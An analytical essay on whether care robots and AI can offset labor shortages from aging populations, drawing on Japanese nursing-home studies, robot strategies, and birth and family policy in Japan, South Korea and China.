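Software that prepares loan applications does not help a hospital that is short of nurses, but the theory does not account for this because it treats young workers as a single group. Rees (2026) concludes in *Old workers, young machines*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that AI and robots could offset the economic effects of an aging workforce, depending on which industries are aging. Machines can most easily replace workers in industries with young workforces, such as finance. They can do less of the work in agriculture and health care, which employ many people and have older workforces.

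The OECD paper *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies* offers similar evidence. It uses an international survey of adult skills to estimate the share of people's work that AI could automate, and finds that this share drops quickly with age.

Suppose that 15 people in finance and 60 in health care will retire over the next ten years, and that machines could do the work of 30 people in finance and 20 in health care. Machines would fill all 15 vacancies in finance but only 20 of the 60 in health care, which is fewer than half of the 75 in total. They would also replace 15 people in finance who still want to work. If those 15 people moved to health care, two-thirds of the vacancies would be filled.

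Few bankers will retrain as nurses at 50, but people starting work can choose nursing instead. Payroll data on young workers suggest this may already be happening in the United States. Nurses need years of training, though, and young people will only choose the work in large numbers if the pay and hours are good enough. In many countries the government sets most nurses' pay.

Farming may have more room for machines than its place on Rees's list suggests. American farms mechanized further when they could no longer hire as many Mexican workers, so how much farm work machines do depends partly on how hard it is to find people. Farms still pick fruit largely by hand, but a shortage of workers could lead them to mechanize that too.

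Health care is a harder case because the number of older patients grows as nurses and doctors retire. Higher wages would give engineers a strong reason to build machines for this work, including the care robots that some countries have tried to introduce. Until those machines can do much of the job, hospitals and care homes can fill their vacancies only by hiring workers from other industries or from abroad.

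## Robots in elder care

Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in 2022 and will need about 2.72 million in 2040, according to slides that its health ministry presented in June 2026. The workforce shrank by about 29,000 in 2023, to 2.126 million, and grew by only 487 in 2024, according to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026). If it stays at that size, machines will have to save more than a fifth of the labor that elder care would otherwise need in 2040.

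Labor shortages encourage automation less in Japanese elder care than in most industries, because the government sets the price of publicly insured care and nursing homes can't charge more to fund higher wages. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7 percent above the average minimum wage, although care employers compete for staff much harder than employers in other industries. Since 2015 the government has therefore helped nursing homes buy robots, and most of the good evidence on care robots comes from Japan.

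### What machines do, task by task

Japan's official definition of a care robot includes lifting machines, talking dolls, and sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26 percent of which had at least one robot.

| Task | Machine | Share of nursing homes with one, 2017 |
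|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, mainly at night | Bed sensors and cameras | 14.9% |
| Lifting | Suits that support the worker's body | 4.7% |
| Lifting | Machines that carry the resident's weight | 3.3% |
| Bathing | Powered bathing aids | 2.9% |
| Company | Talking or animal-shaped robots | 2.8% |
| Walking indoors | Powered walking aids | 0.8% |
| Toileting | Toileting aids | 0.5% |

Care workers in Japan lift residents about 40 times a day, 凤凰网 reports, and 14 percent of those who quit blame lower back pain. Lifting robots seem to help more with the pain than with saving time. In a government pilot in 40 homes, they protected workers' hips, but staff said the machines that carry the resident were slow to use. If two workers need three minutes to lift someone by hand and one worker with a machine needs six, the home saves no labor, but the worker avoids back strain and doesn't have to wait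 for a colleague.

With a monitoring system, night staff can see who is asleep and skip those rooms. In another government survey, 32 percent of workers who had used one said they made fewer room visits, and 42 percent said they felt less mental strain. By contrast, 72 percent of the more than 700 managers Eggleston and colleagues surveyed in January 2020 agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' stress. The workers are probably the better guide, since they make the night rounds themselves.

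Helping someone use a toilet or changing a nappy is intimate and takes up much of a care worker's day, but it is among the least automated care tasks. Nursing staff welcome machines for heavy or indirect work but have more doubts about robots that bathe, feed or comfort people.

Automation has gone furthest in paperwork. Fukuoka Prefecture surveyed its care providers in autumn 2025, and 1,386 of them, or 17 percent, replied. About 28 percent of those had care robots, fully or partly installed, while 74 percent had either robots or information technology, so at least 46 percent had software or other IT but no robot. Because the response rate was low and the replies include services that visit people at home, the robot figure isn't comparable with the 26 percent for nursing homes in 2017.

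Adoption varies widely in other countries. In Taiwan, nearly half of care facilities have adopted "smart care" technology or plan to within a year, according to *Adoption and Needs of Smart Care Technologies in Long-Term Care Facilities*, but that category includes facility management software. Most of the nursing assistants interviewed at five facilities in Sichuan, China, for the 2026 study *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* had little or no experience working with robots.

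### How subsidies reveal the effect on staffing

In the 2017 survey, care homes that had bought robots were larger than those that hadn't, and 59 percent of them had raised wages to keep staff, compared with 45 percent of the others. If homes with robots also have more workers, the robots may not be the reason.

Eggleston and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences between Japan's 47 prefectures. In 2017 a prefecture that offered subsidies typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). The number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidize ranged from none to 1.16 per nursing home. The researchers used this planned number as an instrument for whether a home had a robot, much as studies of factory robots used robot adoption abroad. One more planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had a robot by 43 percentage points.

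If two prefectures were alike except that one planned half a robot more per home, adoption there would be about 21 percentage points higher. If its homes also had 6 percent more care workers on average, and the subsidy affected staffing only through robots, the extra adopters would account for the whole difference and must have gained about 28 percent on average. The study reports an effect of this size. The table gives its estimates in log points, with standard errors in brackets.

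| | Regular employees | Non-regular employees | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | −8 (12) | +106 (17) | +28 (7) |
| Nurses | 0 (12) | +78 (26) | +39 (13) |
| All staff | −4 (14) | +76 (15) | +26 (11) |

Non-regular employees, who have temporary or part-time contracts with fewer benefits, account for the entire increase. Eggleston and colleagues say that robots roughly doubled the number of non-regular care workers, from an average of about 12 per home. But a gain of 106 log points is almost a tripling, to about 35, in homes that employ 42 care workers in total. It is hard to believe that a few bed sensors had such a large effect.

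In a simple comparison that adjusts for the homes' characteristics, homes with robots have only 4 percent more care workers. The researchers think this understates the effect because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots. They may be right, but the instrument also has a weakness. Municipalities ask nursing homes about their plans to buy robots, and the prefecture builds its plan from the answers. A high planned number may therefore partly reflect ambitious managers, who might have hired more people anyway. Eggleston and colleagues show that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar populations and labor markets, but this doesn't rule out differences between managers.

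The survey also counted employees rather than hours worked. If a home replaces six full-time workers on 40 hours a week with twelve part-timers on 20, it has six more employees but the same amount of labor. A shift like this probably explains part of the result. Custodial homes were already 97 percent full, prices were fixed, and robots had no clear effect on revenue, so a home would probably have struggled to pay for a quarter more labor. Eggleston and colleagues accept that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may be neutral.

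The evidence on retention is more encouraging. Robots lowered the share of managers who reported trouble keeping staff by 26 percentage points, from about a third, though the margin of error is nearly as large as the effect. Staff turnover fell too little to distinguish from chance. Monthly wages were nearly the same in homes with and without robots. Homes with robots were more likely to employ foreign workers, but the subsidy comparison gives no sign that robots changed how many of them homes hired.

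The method worked only for the early years of the program, because by 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures offered subsidies, leaving too little variation to compare. The subsidies have also grown. Government guidance for fiscal 2025 allows up to 1 million yen for each lifting or bathing robot and 300,000 yen for other types, so homes can now buy heavier equipment than most did in 2017.

### Later surveys and the quality of care

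Three of the same economists, Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston, surveyed nursing homes in 2020 and 2022 and found much smaller differences. They report in a brief for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, that doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3 percent more care staff, or roughly 1.2 people per home. Staff also left less often. In a university press release that Engineers Ireland reprinted, Lee adds that homes with robots wanted more part-time, less experienced workers and fewer experienced ones.

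Residents also seem to have done better in homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots. These homes restrained residents less often and reported fewer bed sores. ITIF (2024), another Washington think tank, reports 26 percent fewer bed sores, 7 percent fewer night-time accidents and 3 percent fewer full-time care workers. These are correlations, and a well-run home may both buy sensors and turn its residents in bed on time. But homes with more mobility robots, which help residents move about by themselves, had more falls, so it is less likely that good management explains everything.

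If the smaller estimates are about right, robots have made care jobs somewhat easier to fill. None of these studies found that homes could look after the same residents with fewer hours of work, the gain that a country with a shrinking workforce needs most.

### A care home where the robots made work

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home, watching staff work first without robots and then during the introduction of three. In *Relatives and Robots*, an AAGE interview about the research, Wright lists them as a lifting machine called Hug, a robotic baby seal called Paro and a child-sized humanoid called Pepper, all of which the home abandoned.

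Staff had to fetch the robots, start them, clean them, explain them repeatedly to residents, watch them in use and put them away. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright's complaint that the robots "themselves required care". Wright's book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, reports that 86 percent of the staff had back pain, yet several workers disliked the lifting machine, Hug. They felt that it was disrespectful to residents and made their own work less worthwhile, because lifting someone is also a chance to joke, talk and notice how they are. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024), a review of the book, adds that Hug did not allow for the variety of human bodies. The review also argues that another robot, Paro, may have done better than Wright allows.

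The one home Wright studied can't represent thousands, and a home that fails with three products might succeed with others. Its robots also differed from those in the surveys. Most homes that had robots in 2017 had bed sensors, which work unattended once installed, while the home Wright studied tried machines that need an operator for every use. Wright's findings on Hug and Pepper could therefore hold alongside the economists' findings on sensors.

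Wright's findings also make the staffing numbers harder to interpret. If robots create chores, a home that buys them needs more staff, and the extra part-timers would reflect the added work rather than more attractive jobs. The fall in complaints about retention is evidence against this explanation, but only data on hours could settle the question.

### Companion robots

The social robot Paro moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it, and care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia. More than 80 percent of local care institutions in Denmark had one by 2019, according to *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*. Danish staff use it to calm agitated residents, lift their mood and help them sleep. Few studies are large enough for firm statistical conclusions, partly because the robots are expensive, according to the same review.

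In a small randomized trial in New Zealand, Hayley Robinson and colleagues found that residents who spent time with Paro, a robotic seal, for 12 weeks became less lonely than those who did not. Wendy Moyle and colleagues ran a much larger randomized trial in Australia, in which 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes received Paro, the same seal with its electronics switched off, or ordinary care. Paro improved mood and agitation compared with ordinary care, but it did better than the switched-off seal only in getting residents to look at it and talk to it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold, which costs far less than a robot.

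Humanoid companion robots have been less successful. Huisman and Kort's *Two-Year Use of Care Robot Zora in Dutch Nursing Homes* (2019) followed the use of Zora, a small talking robot, in 14 care organizations. Staff used it for entertainment and exercise sessions, and its long start-up time was one of the obstacles.

Reducing loneliness is worth doing for its own sake, but it saves labor only if a resident with a robot needs less attention from staff. In these settings, staff usually bring the robot, stay with it and take it away.

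### Humanoids and AI in 2025 and 2026

Better AI has renewed interest in general-purpose robots, which could in principle do several care tasks instead of one. In November 2026, researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo, with partners in Edinburgh and Abu Dhabi, showed a wheeled humanoid called AIREC moving a "patient" from a bed to a wheelchair without human help.

The AIREC robot was tested on a dummy 155 centimeters tall and weighing 15 kilograms, with its wrists and knees loosely tied to make it easier to handle. The robot's shoulders are too weak for a person of about 50 kilograms or more. It learned the movement by trial and error in a computer simulation, then repeated it on the real machine without adjusting to what happened along the way. A frightened 85-year-old who grabs the bed rail would be much harder to handle than the dummy.

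The Japanese robot RIBA-II lifted people in demonstrations in 2011, but six years later only 3 percent of nursing homes had a machine that carries a resident's weight. AIREC learns new movements far more easily than RIBA-II could, so progress may be quicker. However, successful demonstrations have been a poor guide to how soon homes will buy the product.

Trials in hospitals and care homes have so far focused on jobs that don't involve touching anyone. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a wheeled humanoid called D1 that carried dishes on a tray at Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya. Another Japanese developer is working on a robot that shakes out and folds laundry. The developer's staff said they want to take over tasks care workers don't have to do themselves (서, 2026, *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은*). Charm Care, which runs private homes for the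 elderly, has been trying out humanoids from Donut Robotics since July 2026 and is investing 300 million yen in the startup, according to a company press release, *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026). In China, the Shenzhen company Zuowei sells humanoids meant to help with toileting, bathing and feeding, and care homes in several cities are testing similar products.

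The developers and operators have published no figures for how many staff hours any of these machines saved. Carrying and folding are probably the right place to start, because mistakes there do less harm than mistakes in lifting residents. The possible savings are limited, though. If a worker on an eight-hour shift spends one hour on laundry and dishes and another on records, machines that did half of this work would save an hour, or 12.5 percent of the shift. That is a little over half of the saving Japan needs by 2040. To save the rest, robots would have to help with lifting, washing and toileting, where they have made the least progress.

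### Elder care, grandparents and births

Robots that care for old people could affect births by freeing relatives' time. Families provide much of the care that frail people receive, and wives, daughters and daughters-in-law do most of this work.

Few women who look after elderly parents are about to have a baby. If mothers are about 30 when their children are born, a woman with a newborn has a mother of 60 and a grandmother of 90, and the 60-year-old usually looks after the 90-year-old. Elder care therefore competes mainly with the help that grandparents give with grandchildren. Where people have children late, it competes directly with having them. A couple who start a family at 38 may have parents in their seventies who already need help, and if both partners are only children, they have four parents between them and no siblings to share the work.

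Help from grandparents seems to raise births. The economists Erich Battistin, Michele De Nadai and Mario Padula studied Italian pension reforms that kept people in work longer, which left some grandparents with less free time for reasons unrelated to their children's family plans. In close-knit families, one more grandparent available during the early childbearing years raised the number of children by about 5 percent. There is much less research on whether caring for a frail parent discourages people from having children.

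The Italian figure suggests the most that robots could add to births. If elder care kept a grandmother from helping with grandchildren in one family out of five, and machines freed all of her time, births would rise by about 1 percent. In South Korea, that is less than 0.01 children per woman. The gain would disappear if the grandmothers took paid jobs instead, as governments short of workers want. Raising the pension age fills jobs, but judging by the Italian evidence, it also reduces births somewhat.

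Nobody has shown that robots free any of this time. Research on care robots covers nursing homes almost exclusively. Machines suit nursing homes better than families because one lifting machine can serve a whole corridor but would stand idle for most of the day in a private house. In the 2017 survey, larger nursing homes were more likely to have robots for much the same reason. In a 2025 survey, family carers in Hungary were keen on robots that help with moving around, daily chores and emergency calls, but hesitant about using them for feeding and personal care, which are among the tasks that tie a carer to the house.

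Robots could also help families indirectly by allowing nursing homes to take more residents. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found more residents in homes with more monitoring and lifting robots, but those homes also had longer waiting lists. In 2017, Japanese custodial homes had one care worker or nurse, often part-time, for every 1.2 residents. At that ratio, ten more residents would require about eight more staff and help ten families at most.

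## Automation and birth policy in Japan, South Korea and China

Japan, South Korea and China have some of the lowest birth rates in the world. All three now subsidize robots and pay parents to have children. Their governments hope to automate many kinds of work, including care.

| | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births in 2025 | 671,270 | 250,000 to 260,000 | 7.92 million |
| TFR in 2025 | 1.14 | about 0.8 | about 1 (estimate) |
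| Latest births against a year earlier | +0.4% (January–June 2026) | +15.8% (April–June 2026) | −17% (2025) |
| Population now | 123 million | 51.8 million | 1,405 million |
| Projected population | 87 million in 2070 | 36.2 million in 2072 | 633 million in 2100 |

The birth figures are official, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *1〜6月の出生数32万458人、前年同期を1379人上回る 東京都で1864人増 人口動態統計月報* (2026), 이데일리's *4년 만에 출생아 25만명대 회복…합계출산율로 0.8명대* (2026) and 张's *国家卫健委：2025年全年出生人口792万人* (2026). China does not publish a TFR every year. The UN put China's rate at about 1.0 in 2024, and it is probably slightly lower now because births have fallen since then. The projections for Japan and South Korea come from their governments, and the one for China comes from the UN.

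### Japan's births

Japan's total fertility rate fell for the tenth year in a row in 2025, and births were the lowest since records began in 1899. Births fell to this level about 15 years earlier than officially projected, according to Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. The projection of 87 million people in 2070 assumes that the fertility rate will settle at about 1.36, so the population will probably be smaller than that unless immigration rises.

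Births in Japan rose by 1,379 in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, after falling 3.3 percent in the first half of 2025. Tokyo had 1,864 more births, while the rest of the country had 485 fewer. Births up to August were level with the year before, according to preliminary figures (春夏冬, 2026, *8月の婚姻6万9385組、前年同月比61.8％増 7月は32.3％減 人口動態統計速報*). This is better than it looks, because 2026 is a "fire horse" year in the traditional calendar. An old superstition holds that girls born in such years bring their husbands bad luck, and births fell by a quarter in the last one, 1966.

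Tokyo made nurseries free for all young children in September 2025. Most babies born in early 2026 were conceived before then, though their parents may have known that free places were coming. Tokyo also attracts young adults from the rest of the country, so its births can rise even if the number of children per woman stays the same. Its TFR of 0.98 was still the lowest of any prefecture in 2025.

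Most of the long fall in Japanese births comes from fewer marriages, since only about 2 percent of babies in Japan have unmarried parents. Annual marriages fell from about 800,000 at the start of the century to 489,000 recently, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya'da doğurganlık oranı en düşük seviyeye geriledi*. That is a 39 percent drop, compared with a 44 percent drop in births between 2000 and 2025. Machines that make life easier for married parents would do nothing about most of this decline unless they also made marriage more attractive.

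### Ten million robots by 2040

The Japanese government adopted its *AI Robotics Strategy* in March 2026 and amended it in May. The government aims to have about 10 million AI robots at work in Japan by 2040, and to win more than 30 percent of a world market that it expects to be worth 60 trillion yen. The target covers general-purpose robots that move around, judge their surroundings and choose what to do, but not self-driving cars or drones. The goal of 10 million is more than 20 times the number of industrial robots in Japanese factories in 2023, which was about 435,000.

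The strategy covers 18 fields, including factories, shipyards, warehouses, building sites, shops, hotels, hospitals, care homes, farms, waste disposal, policing and defense. Industry ministry slides from April 2026 listed 16. The government has since added health care and food, though detailed plans for both were still pending in May. Meeting the targets for manufacturing and logistics in the strategy's roadmap would require a steep rise from current levels.

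| Field | Robots in 2030 | Robots in 2040 | Growth per year needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-batch manufacturing | 160,000 | 2.21 million | 30% |
| Logistics | 80,000 | 1.6 million | 35% |

These two fields make up less than two-fifths of the 10 million. The ministries calculated the targets assuming that all the necessary policy support would be available.

Until about 2030 the plan concentrates on robots that patrol or move things, since those jobs don't need fast or precise movement. It starts with eight tasks that many industries share, such as inspection, carrying, cleaning and loading pallets. Work that needs fingers, such as pinching, kneading or fitting parts together, comes later. The ministries accept that AI-controlled robots can so far do only simple work and have problems with speed and accuracy. In care homes, the first eight tasks cover only recording data, tidying rooms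 and serving meals, so the plan offers little help with lifting, bathing and toileting before the 2030s.

Japan's government published robot strategies in 2015 and 2019, and now admits that robots spread less than it had hoped. Too few engineering firms could fit robots into workplaces outside factories. High prices also kept demand low, so makers would not invest in the mass production that could have lowered prices. The industry ministry reports that Japanese firms had 66 percent of the world market for industrial robots in 2022 but only 12 percent of the market for service robots.

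This time the state itself plans to buy robots regularly, for disaster response, construction, defense and research, according to the government's summary of the policy package. It also plans a safety certificate that buyers would need to get a subsidy. The largest known sum is for software. Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank, NEC, Honda, Sony and others, can receive up to 1 trillion yen over five years to build an AI model for robots, including 387.3 billion yen in the 2026 fiscal year, according to IT之家's *日本目标到2040年部署1000万台AI机器人，应对劳动力短缺* (2026). The full amount depends on results, according to Thanh Hà's *Japan aims for 10 million AI robots to work*. Researchers plan to release an open-source first version of a Japanese model for controlling robots around June 2027.

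Japan's Cabinet Office estimates that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could cut working time by 17.2 percent on average, equal to the work of about 12 million people (内閣府 2026). Digital Today's *Japan to invest 100 trillion won in physical AI through 2040* reports a projected fall of about 15 million in the working-age population over the next 20 years. Roughly four in five people of working age have a job, so the country would lose about 12 million workers, nearly the same number the technology could replace. But the Cabinet Office's estimate assumes that every workplace uses the technology fully and that people whose tasks disappear can do the jobs that remain.

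Nobody can yet measure whether the plan is working. The first targets are set for 2030, and counting robots would not show how many hours of work they saved.

### Family policy since the "1.57 shock"

In 1990 the Japanese government announced that the TFR had dropped to 1.57 the year before, lower than in the fire horse year of 1966. The press called it the "1.57 shock", and governments have added family policies since. A law on childcare leave took effect in 1992, and the 1994 Angel Plan expanded nurseries. Preschool became free in 2019 for children aged three to five. In 2023 the government announced about 3.6 trillion yen a year in extra spending on children.

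Japan's total fertility rate fell to 1.26 in 2005, recovered to 1.45 in 2015 and then fell to today's record low. Weil concludes that the many rounds of policy may have had some effect but did not bring a lasting recovery. Nursery places grew quickly while the rate was rising, but women who had postponed children were also having them then, so it is hard to say how much the nurseries contributed.

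Japan's child payments are also small compared with what a child costs. Since October 2024 parents have received 15,000 yen a month for a child under three and 10,000 a month from then until the end of high school, or 30,000 a month for a third child. A family receives about 2.3 million yen in total for a first child, or half a year of average pay. Judging by the household formula and the Swedish lottery study, raising fertility to replacement would take a payment for each child worth more than two and a half years of both partners' pay.

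### South Korea's rising births

South Korea has more robots per factory worker than any other country, and its births are now rising faster than almost anywhere else. Its total fertility rate rose from 0.72 in 2023 to about 0.8 in 2025, and births passed 250,000 for the first time since 2021. In the second quarter of 2026, births rose by 15.8 percent, the fastest growth on record.

The unusually large generation born between 1991 and 1995 explains little of South Korea's recent recovery in births, though Korean demographers often point to it. The country had more than 700,000 births a year in that period, and people born then are now in their early thirties, the usual age for a first child. A larger number of women raises births without raising the total fertility rate, but births and the fertility rate both rose by roughly a tenth between 2023 and 2025.

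Marriage explains more of the recovery in South Korean births. Few Korean women have children outside marriage, and the Chinese business outlet Yicai links the recovery to a rise in weddings since 2024. Marriages rose by almost 15 percent that year, partly because couples had put off weddings during the pandemic. The Korean news outlet Edaily reports that the additional births in 2025 were mostly first children, and mostly to women in their late thirties. This looks like couples catching up on delayed births. If so, part of the rise in the total fertility rate will fade once they have caught up, unless many of them have a second child.

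Government payments may also have helped. Since 2024 parents have received 1 million won a month during a baby's first year and 500,000 a month during the second, plus a voucher of at least 2 million won at birth. The total is about 20 million won, or roughly five months of average full-time pay. Families with a newborn can also get cheap mortgages, and parental leave pays more than it used to. The timing is consistent with these measures having helped, but they coincided with the delayed weddings, and no one has yet separated the effects of the two.

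South Korea will find it harder to sustain births in the coming years. Women born in 2002, when births had dropped below 500,000, will reach the usual age of motherhood around 2035, and there are about 30 percent fewer of them than in the generation having children now. The TFR would have to rise to about 1.15 by then to keep births at today's level. The official projection of 36 million people in 2072, cited in South China Morning Post's *Robots to the rescue as South Korea battles severe labour crunch* (2026), already assumes a recovery to about 1.08. It also expected the TFR to hit a low of 0.65 in 2025, so the recovery is ahead of the projection for now.

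### Shops, soldiers and companions

Automation in South Korea is most visible in shops. By the end of 2024 the country had about 9,000 unstaffed stores, most open around the clock. A payment company estimates that their number quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. They sell coffee, noodles, flowers, pet supplies and clothes. Lounge X runs eight cafes where a robot arm makes the drinks and nobody works on site. Its chief executive, Kim Dongjin, told Reuters that the number of baristas in their early twenties is "drastically declining".

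Owners also mention rising wages, and petty crime is rare enough for shops to trust their customers. Many of these stores, though, save labor mainly by having customers do work that employees used to do. A clothing shop, for example, can operate with a payment screen and a camera, without robots.

South Korea's armed forces can't easily recruit foreigners to solve their troop shortage. The country drafts young men for at least 18 months. Its military shrank by about 20 percent in six years, to some 450,000 troops in 2025, as the number of 20-year-old men dropped from 330,000 to 230,000. The defense ministry plans to use more drones, automated border surveillance and unmanned vehicles. Birth policy can't increase the number of conscripts before the 2040s. Only about 118,000 boys were born in 2023, so when they turn 20 in 2043, the military will have about half as many young men to draft as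 it has now.

Local governments have given more than 10,000 talking dolls to older people who live alone. The dolls remind their owners to take medicine and can alert a social worker if an owner doesn't move for a long time. They may prevent some deaths and ease loneliness, but they replace visits and phone calls rather than the physical work that nursing homes struggle to staff.

South Korea's industrial policy is similar to Japan's but has an earlier deadline. In December 2023 the industry ministry set a goal of one million robots in factories and services by 2030, with more than 3 trillion won of public and private investment. In 2025 it formed an alliance of robot makers, universities and large manufacturers to develop humanoid robots. Korea already has more robots per factory worker than any other country, so progress will depend on services, where restaurants and care homes are small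 and have little money to invest.

### China's births and child subsidies

Chinese births fell from 10.62 million in 2021 to 9.02 million in 2023, rose to 9.54 million in 2024 and then dropped to 7.92 million in 2025. The rise in 2024 came in the Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese parents consider lucky. Marriages fell by a fifth that year, which made a drop in births in 2025 likely regardless of government policy. Deaths exceeded births by 3.39 million in 2025. People aged 65 and over now make up 15.9 percent of the population, almost as large a share as children aged 15 and under.

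China's government spent more than three decades limiting births. It began allowing all couples to have two children in 2016 and three in 2021, but births rose only briefly before falling again. In July 2025 it announced the first national payment for parents, 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, backdated to January. By July 2026, 25.16 million people had received that year's payment, according to Yicai. About 26.5 million children were born between 2023 and 2025, so most eligible families are already getting the money.

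China's subsidy pays 10,800 yuan per child over three years, about a quarter of one year's average disposable income per person. The program costs roughly 90 billion yuan a year, less than 0.1 percent of the country's GDP. Evidence from lottery winners suggests that a payment this small would raise births too little to notice. Nearly all babies born in 2025 were conceived before the subsidy was announced, so that year's fall in births does not show that it failed. Births in 2026 will be the first fair test of its effect.

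China is expanding childcare faster than its payments to parents. It had 6.66 million nursery places for children under three at the end of 2025, 16 percent more than a year earlier, but that is only about one place for every four such children. The government also wants to make giving birth almost free.

### A market for humanoids before the customers arrive

China's industry ministry published guidelines for humanoid robots in November 2023, calling for mass production by 2025 and a reliable supply chain by 2027. A separate plan aimed to double the number of robots per factory worker between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 the government announced a state-backed fund meant to draw about 1 trillion yuan into AI, robotics and other new technologies.

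Factories still find humanoid robots too expensive, unsteady and unproven to buy. The Chinese state has therefore created customers, according to Andersen's *Enbarnspolitiken tömde Kina på arbetskraft* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Publicly funded training centers buy the robots and employ people to steer them by hand through tasks such as picking up objects. The centers send the recordings to the robot makers, who use them to train better software. This gives the makers income and data before they have commercial customers.

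A manager at one center said that only two or three hours of an eight-hour day produced usable recordings, and the centers sell only a small part of their data to companies such as carmakers. If most of the demand comes from the state, sales figures don't show whether the robots can do a job. China built its solar and electric-car industries in a similar way, accepting overcapacity and many bankruptcies, and both now lead the world. But early solar panels already produced electricity and only had to become cheaper, whereas humanoids also have to become able to do the work.

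China's government supports humanoid robots partly because the country's workforce is shrinking. It also wants an industry that does not depend on American technology the way China's chipmakers do, and would probably support humanoids even if the birth rate were much higher.

### Fast growth and slow-changing families

The three countries have all had very rapid economic growth, which may help explain their birth rates. Goldin (2024, *Babies and the Macroeconomy*) asks why some countries with moderate fertility in the 1980s now have total fertility rates below 1.3, while others whose births fell earlier have stayed above that level. The first group, which includes Japan, South Korea, Italy and Spain, grew rapidly after the Second World War following long stagnation or decline. The second group, which includes Sweden, France and the United States, became rich more gradually.

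Goldin argues that beliefs change more slowly than incomes, and that the resulting conflict between men and women and between old and young lowers births. At 2 percent annual growth, incomes rise by about 80 percent in 30 years, so parents and children live in fairly similar worlds. At 7 percent, close to South Korea's pace during its boom, incomes rise more than sevenfold. A woman who grew up in such an economy could get an education and a career that her mother never had, but her husband and his parents might still expect her to run the home as their own mothers did.

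Time-use surveys fit this account. In OECD figures, Japanese women did about three hours more unpaid work a day than men. The gap was nearly as large in South Korea and less than an hour in Sweden. China was not in her main comparison, but it grew even faster, and its birth rate has since fallen to a similar level.

The argument rests on about a dozen countries, which differ in many other ways. South Korea, for example, also has very expensive private tutoring, high house prices around Seoul and long working hours. The gap between the two groups has also narrowed. Finland and Canada had total fertility rates of about 1.25 in 2024, although men there do far more housework than men in Japan. Fast growth may explain why births fell so far in some countries in the 1990s, but it may not explain why they are now falling almost everywhere.

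If AI raised growth in rich countries from 2 to 5 percent a year, incomes would double in 14 years instead of 35. Goldin's argument would then predict another conflict between generations only if growth changed women's opportunities faster than families' expectations of them. In Korea, growth moved women from farms to cities and into offices. AI might instead push women out of office work, since young women hold many of the jobs most exposed to it. They would then have less to lose in their careers by marrying, though the evidence on insecure work suggests that they would still wait to have children.

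Automation could also narrow the gap in housework and care between women and men. AI researchers surveyed in Japan and the UK expected, on average, that robots and software would do 39 percent of this work. If that cut women's and men's hours by the same proportion, the three-hour gap in Japan would shrink to less than two hours, still about twice the gap in Sweden. On Goldin's account, fertility would be most at risk in countries where AI brings sudden growth and women still do nearly all the housework, such as India, whose TFR is already slightly below replacement.

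### Why countries with many robots have few births

The International Federation of Robotics publishes the number of industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers. The table compares it with fertility in 2023.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 factory workers | TFR |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 0.72 |
| Singapore | 770 | 0.97 |
| China | 470 | about 1.0 |
| Germany | 429 | 1.35 |
| Japan | 419 | 1.20 |
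| Sweden | 347 | 1.45 |
| United States | 295 | 1.62 |

The countries with the most robots tend to have the lowest birth rates, but the timing suggests that robots are not the cause. According to Weil, the total fertility rate fell below replacement in Japan in 1974 and in South Korea in 1985, when factories in both countries had at most a small fraction of the robots they have today. South Korea's rate was already below 1.2 in 2002. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries that age faster buy more robots, so low birth rates probably caused some of the robot adoption.

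Rapid industrialization also contributed to both heavy robot use and low birth rates. Japan, South Korea and China grew rich by exporting cars and electronics, the two industries that use the most robots. If Goldin is right, the same rapid growth lowered their birth rates. Very low fertility can also occur without heavy robot use. Spain's total fertility rate was only 1.16 in 2022, and it had far fewer robots than Germany.

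The comparison also depends on how one counts workers. The federation's figure for China is based on about 37 million factory workers, while the country's economic census counted more than 100 million. With the larger number, China would have about 170 robots per 10,000 workers, close to the world average.

Studies within countries give a better idea of how large the effect could be. The largest clear effect in Europe was in Italy, where each extra robot per 10,000 workers lowered fertility by 0.0012 children per woman. Factories employ about 16 percent of South Korean workers, so the country has roughly 160 robots per 10,000 workers overall. If the Italian estimate applied to South Korea, robots would have lowered its TFR by about 0.2. The rate was 1.4 below replacement in 2023, so even this high estimate would explain only a seventh of the shortfall.

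### Robots, migrants and working hours

Critics of these policies argue that governments promote robots to avoid decisions that voters or employers dislike, especially admitting more immigrants and shortening the working day. Defenders argue that machines give governments time for slower reforms to take effect.

Japan's immigration record gives the critics little support. The country had about 2.3 million foreign workers in 2024, nearly three times as many as ten years earlier. That year the government agreed to admit up to 820,000 workers over five years under its main visa for jobs with shortages. The health ministry's plans for staffing care homes include foreign workers, better pay and higher productivity. Japan is both hiring migrants and buying robots, and migrants have arrived much faster than robots for use outside factories.

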